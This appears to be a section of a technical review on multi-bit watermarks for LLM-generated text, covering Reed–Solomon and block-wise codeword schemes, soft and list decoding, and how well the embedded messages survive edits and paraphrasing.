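RSBH, the method of Qu and colleagues, adds redundant symbols with a Reed–Solomon code. The code represents the message as a curve and embeds more points from it than the decoder needs to reconstruct the curve.

For a small example of our own, take two symbols, 3 and 2, and count modulo 7, so that 7 becomes 0 and 8 becomes 1. The encoder does the following:

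1. It uses the symbols to define the line y = 3 + 2x.
2. It calculates y for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gives 3, 5, 0 and 2.
3. It embeds these four symbols instead of the original two.

Suppose edits cause the decoder to read 3, 5, 4 and 2. The line 3 + 2x passes through three of these four points. No other line does, because two different lines cross at most once. The decoder therefore recovers the line and the original message. In general, a code of this kind that turns k symbols into n can correct up to (n − k)/2 wrong symbols, rounded down.

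For 20-bit messages, Qu and colleagues encode four five-bit symbols as six, which lets the decoder correct one wrong symbol. The text must then carry 30 bits, so in 200 tokens each symbol gets 33 tokens on average instead of 50. The extra symbols can still be worthwhile. We calculate that six coded symbols with an error rate of 5% each give a message accuracy of 97%, whereas four uncoded symbols would each need an error rate of 0.8% to match that.

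More redundancy doesn't always help. As with the 20-bit messages discussed earlier, codes that could correct two wrong symbols did worse in unedited text than codes that could correct only one at the other three message lengths tested, lowering message accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. By our calculation, about 18% of random six-symbol strings are within one symbol of a valid codeword, so a successful correction is also poor evidence that the text ever carried a message.

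### A provable limit on edits

Qu and colleagues also prove how many edits their watermark can tolerate. They use a one-token context, so replacing a token removes two old votes and adds two new ones. An insertion or a deletion changes no more votes than that. Therefore, η edits remove at most 2η original votes and add at most 2η new ones.

The number of votes for each symbol is used to calculate the probability that a given number of edits changes enough votes to make more symbols wrong than the code can correct. A text's edit bound is the largest number of edits for which this probability is at most 0.1%. For 20-bit messages in 200 tokens, the bound averages 17 edits.

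The bound will be below 17 for some texts. The result also relies on a strong bias of δ = 6 and a short context. With a three-token context, each edit could affect four votes, so we estimate that the same number of changed votes would allow only about eight edits.

The code improved message accuracy in attack experiments with the same settings. When an attacker replaced letters with lookalike characters, which changes the tokens, accuracy was 86.4% with the code and 73.6% without it. The gain was about 10 percentage points after synonym substitution or deletion, and 18 points after paraphrasing, when RSBH still recovered 80% of the messages.

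### A complete codeword in each block

*Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces BREW, which divides the text into blocks of equal length and embeds a complete codeword in each, one bit per token. The two vocabulary lists depend on the key and the block number rather than on a hash of the context, so replacing a token damages only one bit.

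Insertions and deletions do more harm, because they move every later token to a different place in its block. The detector therefore tries several offsets. At each one, it does the following:

1. It decodes every block and takes the message that the most blocks agree on.
2. It uses the key to work out which codeword each block should contain if that message is right.
3. It counts the blocks that decode to exactly this codeword.

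BREW keeps the offset with the most matches and reports a watermark if the share of matching blocks reaches a threshold. In 200-token texts, it detected 96.5% of watermarks after 10% synonym substitution, with a false positive rate of 2%.

*Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) also relies on agreement between blocks. Its detector reads a point from each block and reports a watermark if enough of the points lie on one line. If unwatermarked text gave random points, the chance that at least τ of N points lie on a line would be at most C(N, τ) × 2^(−n(τ − 2)), where n is the number of bits per block and C(N, τ) is the number of ways to choose τ points. With 25 blocks of 12 bits, we calculate that requiring four points on a line keeps this chance below 0.1%. The false positive rate on real text can exceed the bound.

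### Weighing votes by their reliability

An ordinary decoder counts every token as one vote for 0 or 1, even if the model had no choice at that step. Soft decoding instead weights each vote by its reliability. A vote that is right with probability r should get weight ln(r/(1 − r)). Suppose one vote for 1 is 90% reliable and two votes for 0 are each 55% reliable. A simple majority gives 0, but soft decoding gives 1 because the first vote has weight 2.20 and the others have 0.20 each.

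A fixed bias makes reliability vary from step to step. *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), an extension of BREW, adjusts the bias so that the list matching the current bit always ends up with 90% of the probability. If that list starts with a share q, the bias is

δ = ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(q/(1 − q)).

The bias is 2.2 for q = 50% and 4.4 for q = 10%. For q = 95% it is −0.7, so to keep the reliability constant, the encoder makes the right list less likely.

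At low-entropy steps, this rule could force the model to write very unlikely tokens. CORE-BREW therefore limits the bias and skips steps with too little choice. The detector ignores the skipped steps, and in practice it gives all other votes equal weight. It must run the model again to identify which steps to ignore, and edits can cause it to ignore different steps from those the encoder skipped.

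Kim and colleagues tested CORE-BREW on 500-token texts from OPT-1.3B. Detection here means that at least one block matched.

| Edit | BREW detected | CORE-BREW detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% substitution | 65.5% | 70.2% |
| 10% insertion | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Paraphrase by a T5 model | 68.5% | 74.5% |
| Paraphrase by Dipper | 48.5% | 56.7% |

BREW and CORE-BREW both kept the false positive rate below 1%. BREW did much worse than in its own paper, but this test used a different code and text length. Most of CORE-BREW's gain after substitution came from soft decoding, since an otherwise identical version without it detected 66.2%. In unedited text, soft decoding raised detection from 90.7% to 93.8%, which only matched BREW.

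The substitution result is still disappointing. CORE-BREW's code can correct 15 wrong bits in a block of 63, and we calculate that a block would have only about nine if every vote were 90% reliable and a tenth of the tokens then changed at random. Low-entropy steps probably cause many of the remaining failures.

The deletion results are suspiciously good. CORE-BREW detected 93.8% of texts before deletion and all of them after 10% deletion. Deleting 10% of the tokens should remove about six from each block and shift different parts of the block by different amounts, which no single offset can correct. The attack may have deleted fewer tokens than intended.

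CORE-BREW also raised perplexity from 8.5 to 15.3, compared with 13.6 for BREW. Watermarked translations were almost exactly as good as unwatermarked ones, perhaps because translation leaves so little choice that the encoder skipped most steps.

CORE-BREW is also poorly suited to tracing an unknown user, because its detector needs to know which codewords to expect. It can confirm a suspected message, but an investigator without a suspect would have to try many. We calculate that a random block comes close enough to a given codeword for ordinary decoding about once in 53,000 cases. Trying 21 offsets and all 128 possible values of a seven-bit block raises the chance of such a match to as much as 5%.

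### Keeping several candidates

List decoding considers several possible messages instead of just one. CORE-BREW uses it inside its detector, which picks the two least reliable bits in a block, tries all four combinations of their values, and decodes each version. The detector accepts the block only if one result is the expected codeword and the weighted votes support it strongly enough.

A decoder can also give the investigator the whole list of candidate messages, as Yoo and colleagues suggest for MPAC. Suppose a message has 12 four-valued symbols, each with an error rate of 7.5%. The decoder's best guess is right 39% of the time. Also allowing the runner-up for each of the four least certain symbols gives 16 candidates. We calculate that at most one symbol is wrong in 77% of texts and at most two in 94%. The list contains the true message if every wrong symbol is among those four and its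 true value is the runner-up.

The investigator must then choose among 16 accounts. Check bits can help, but offsetting the extra chances of a false match takes four more of them.

### What protection costs in tokens

The first three rows of the table show what a 24-bit user number would need with each code. We calculated the token costs ourselves.

| Protection | Cost |
|---|---|
| Reed–Solomon code with six symbols for every four | 36 embedded bits, so 50% more text for the same number of tokens per symbol |
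| BREW's original code, 31 tokens for 6 bits | 124 tokens to embed the number once |
| CORE-BREW's code, 63 tokens for 7 bits | 252 tokens to embed the number once |
| Soft decoding | No extra tokens if the detector can run the model |
| List of 16 candidates | 4 more check bits, or about 27 tokens at 44 bits per 300 tokens |

Embedding a message only once leaves no spare copy if a block is lost. CORE-BREW's bit accuracy was 85.1% when Kim and colleagues put 49 different bits in 500 tokens, compared with 93.2% when they repeated the same seven bits in every block. If blocks failed independently, only about 32% of the 49-bit messages would be recovered in full. The real share is probably higher, because 5.5% of the texts had no readable block, which suggests that failures cluster in difficult texts.

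### QuantileMark under four kinds of editing

Zhu and colleagues embedded 24 bits in 300-token news articles from Llama-2-7B, then edited the articles in four ways. We calculated the message accuracy, assuming that symbol errors are independent.

| Edit | QuantileMark bit accuracy | QuantileMark AUC | QuantileMark message accuracy | MPAC bit accuracy | MPAC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 0.9995 | 82% | 97.0% | 0.989 |
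| Mixing with 20% unwatermarked text | 97.3% | 0.997 | 61% | 94.4% | 0.985 |
| 20% synonym substitution | 97.1% | 0.996 | 59% | 94.8% | 0.988 |
| 10% deletion | 87.1% | 0.943 | 8% | 88.1% | 0.975 |
| Paraphrase by Dipper | 76.4% | 0.761 | 0.5% | 72.0% | 0.794 |

Mixing two texts does little damage because it disrupts contexts only where they meet. QuantileMark no longer outperforms MPAC after words are deleted. Its detector runs the model on the edited text, so a missing word distorts the probabilities as well as the context hash.

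Surprisingly, 10% deletion did more harm than 20% synonym substitution. We applied our calculation in reverse to estimate how many votes survived each attack on StealthInk, which Zhu and colleagues also tested. Deletion lowered its bit accuracy from 90.0% to 78.4%, which suggests that about 61% of the votes survived, close to the expected 66%. Synonym substitution lowered it only to 86.1%, which suggests that about 85% survived instead of the expected 41%. The substitution attack therefore probably replaced far fewer than 20% of the tokens, perhaps because many words have no suitable synonym.

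### Why another test found almost nothing left

Gloaguen and colleagues report much worse results. They embedded 32 bits in answers of 250 to 350 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B, with settings that barely changed the text's quality. After edits to 10% of the words, message accuracy was zero for every method. Stateful binomial encoding had the highest bit accuracy at 70.7%, while MPAC had about 61% and RSBH 51%. After GPT-5-mini paraphrased the answers, bit accuracy for all methods was between 49.8% and 50.9%, no better than guessing.

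Message length explains part of the gap, since a 32-bit message is harder to recover than a 20- or 24-bit one. The model and its settings also matter, because the texts in this experiment contained less evidence of the message even before any edits. StealthInk recovered 67.8% of the bits from the unedited texts, compared with 90.0% in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

Gloaguen and colleagues repeated the attacks at several limits on perplexity to test the effect of watermark strength. Perplexity was 3.15 without a watermark. The table shows the best bit accuracy each method achieved.

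| Perplexity limit | Basic binomial encoding, 20% deletion | MPAC, 20% deletion | Basic binomial encoding, paraphrase | MPAC, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.3% | 64.3% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| 6 | 79.4% | 72.4% | 52.0% | 51.6% |
| 12 | 88.1% | 82.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% |

A stronger watermark withstands deletion much better, but even at the highest limit, no method recovered more than 6.8% of whole messages after any of the edits. At equal quality, basic binomial encoding withstood deletion and substitution better than the stateful version, which may give bits that seem safe too little margin to survive later edits.

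A stronger watermark doesn't help against GPT-5-mini, so the choice of paraphraser must matter a great deal. From StealthInk's results, we roughly estimate that about 37% of its votes survived Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, but only about 4% survived GPT-5-mini. A rewrite that leaves few runs of four tokens unchanged destroys the signal, however strong it was. RSBH's 80% message accuracy after paraphrasing therefore probably depended on a milder paraphraser as well as on its strong bias and shorter message. Its one-token context also helps, because a vote survives if just two consecutive tokens stay unchanged.

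### Detecting a watermark after the message is lost

A watermark can remain detectable after edits make its message unreadable. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, deletion reduced MPAC's bit accuracy to 88.1%. If symbol errors are independent, we calculate that about 9% of messages would remain intact at that accuracy. The detection AUC was still 0.975.

This is again because the test for presence can use the whole text. In our earlier MPAC example with 24 bits in 300 tokens, replacing 10% of the tokens would reduce the number that match the true message from 144 to about 120. That is still more than three standard deviations above the average of 106 for human text, but we estimate that message accuracy would fall from more than half to less than a tenth.

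Detection still depends on setting the right threshold. With MPAC's default threshold, Kim and colleagues found a false positive rate of 83% after 10% substitution, even though the decoder read 99.2% of the bits correctly in watermarked text. In the BREW paper, Kim and colleagues argue that with stricter thresholds, older multi-bit methods would detect watermarks no better than guessing. This does not hold in general, because MPAC's AUC after deletion was 0.975, and guessing gives 0.5. A threshold set on unwatermarked text could separate most of the watermarked texts from the unwatermarked ones after deletion.

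Paraphrasing weakens both signals. Rewriting text with Dipper reduced the AUC to between 0.65 and 0.79 for the three methods that Zhu and colleagues tested. After GPT-5-mini paraphrased the text, Gloaguen and colleagues could read fewer than 1% of the bits with confidence, no more than they would expect from text without a watermark.
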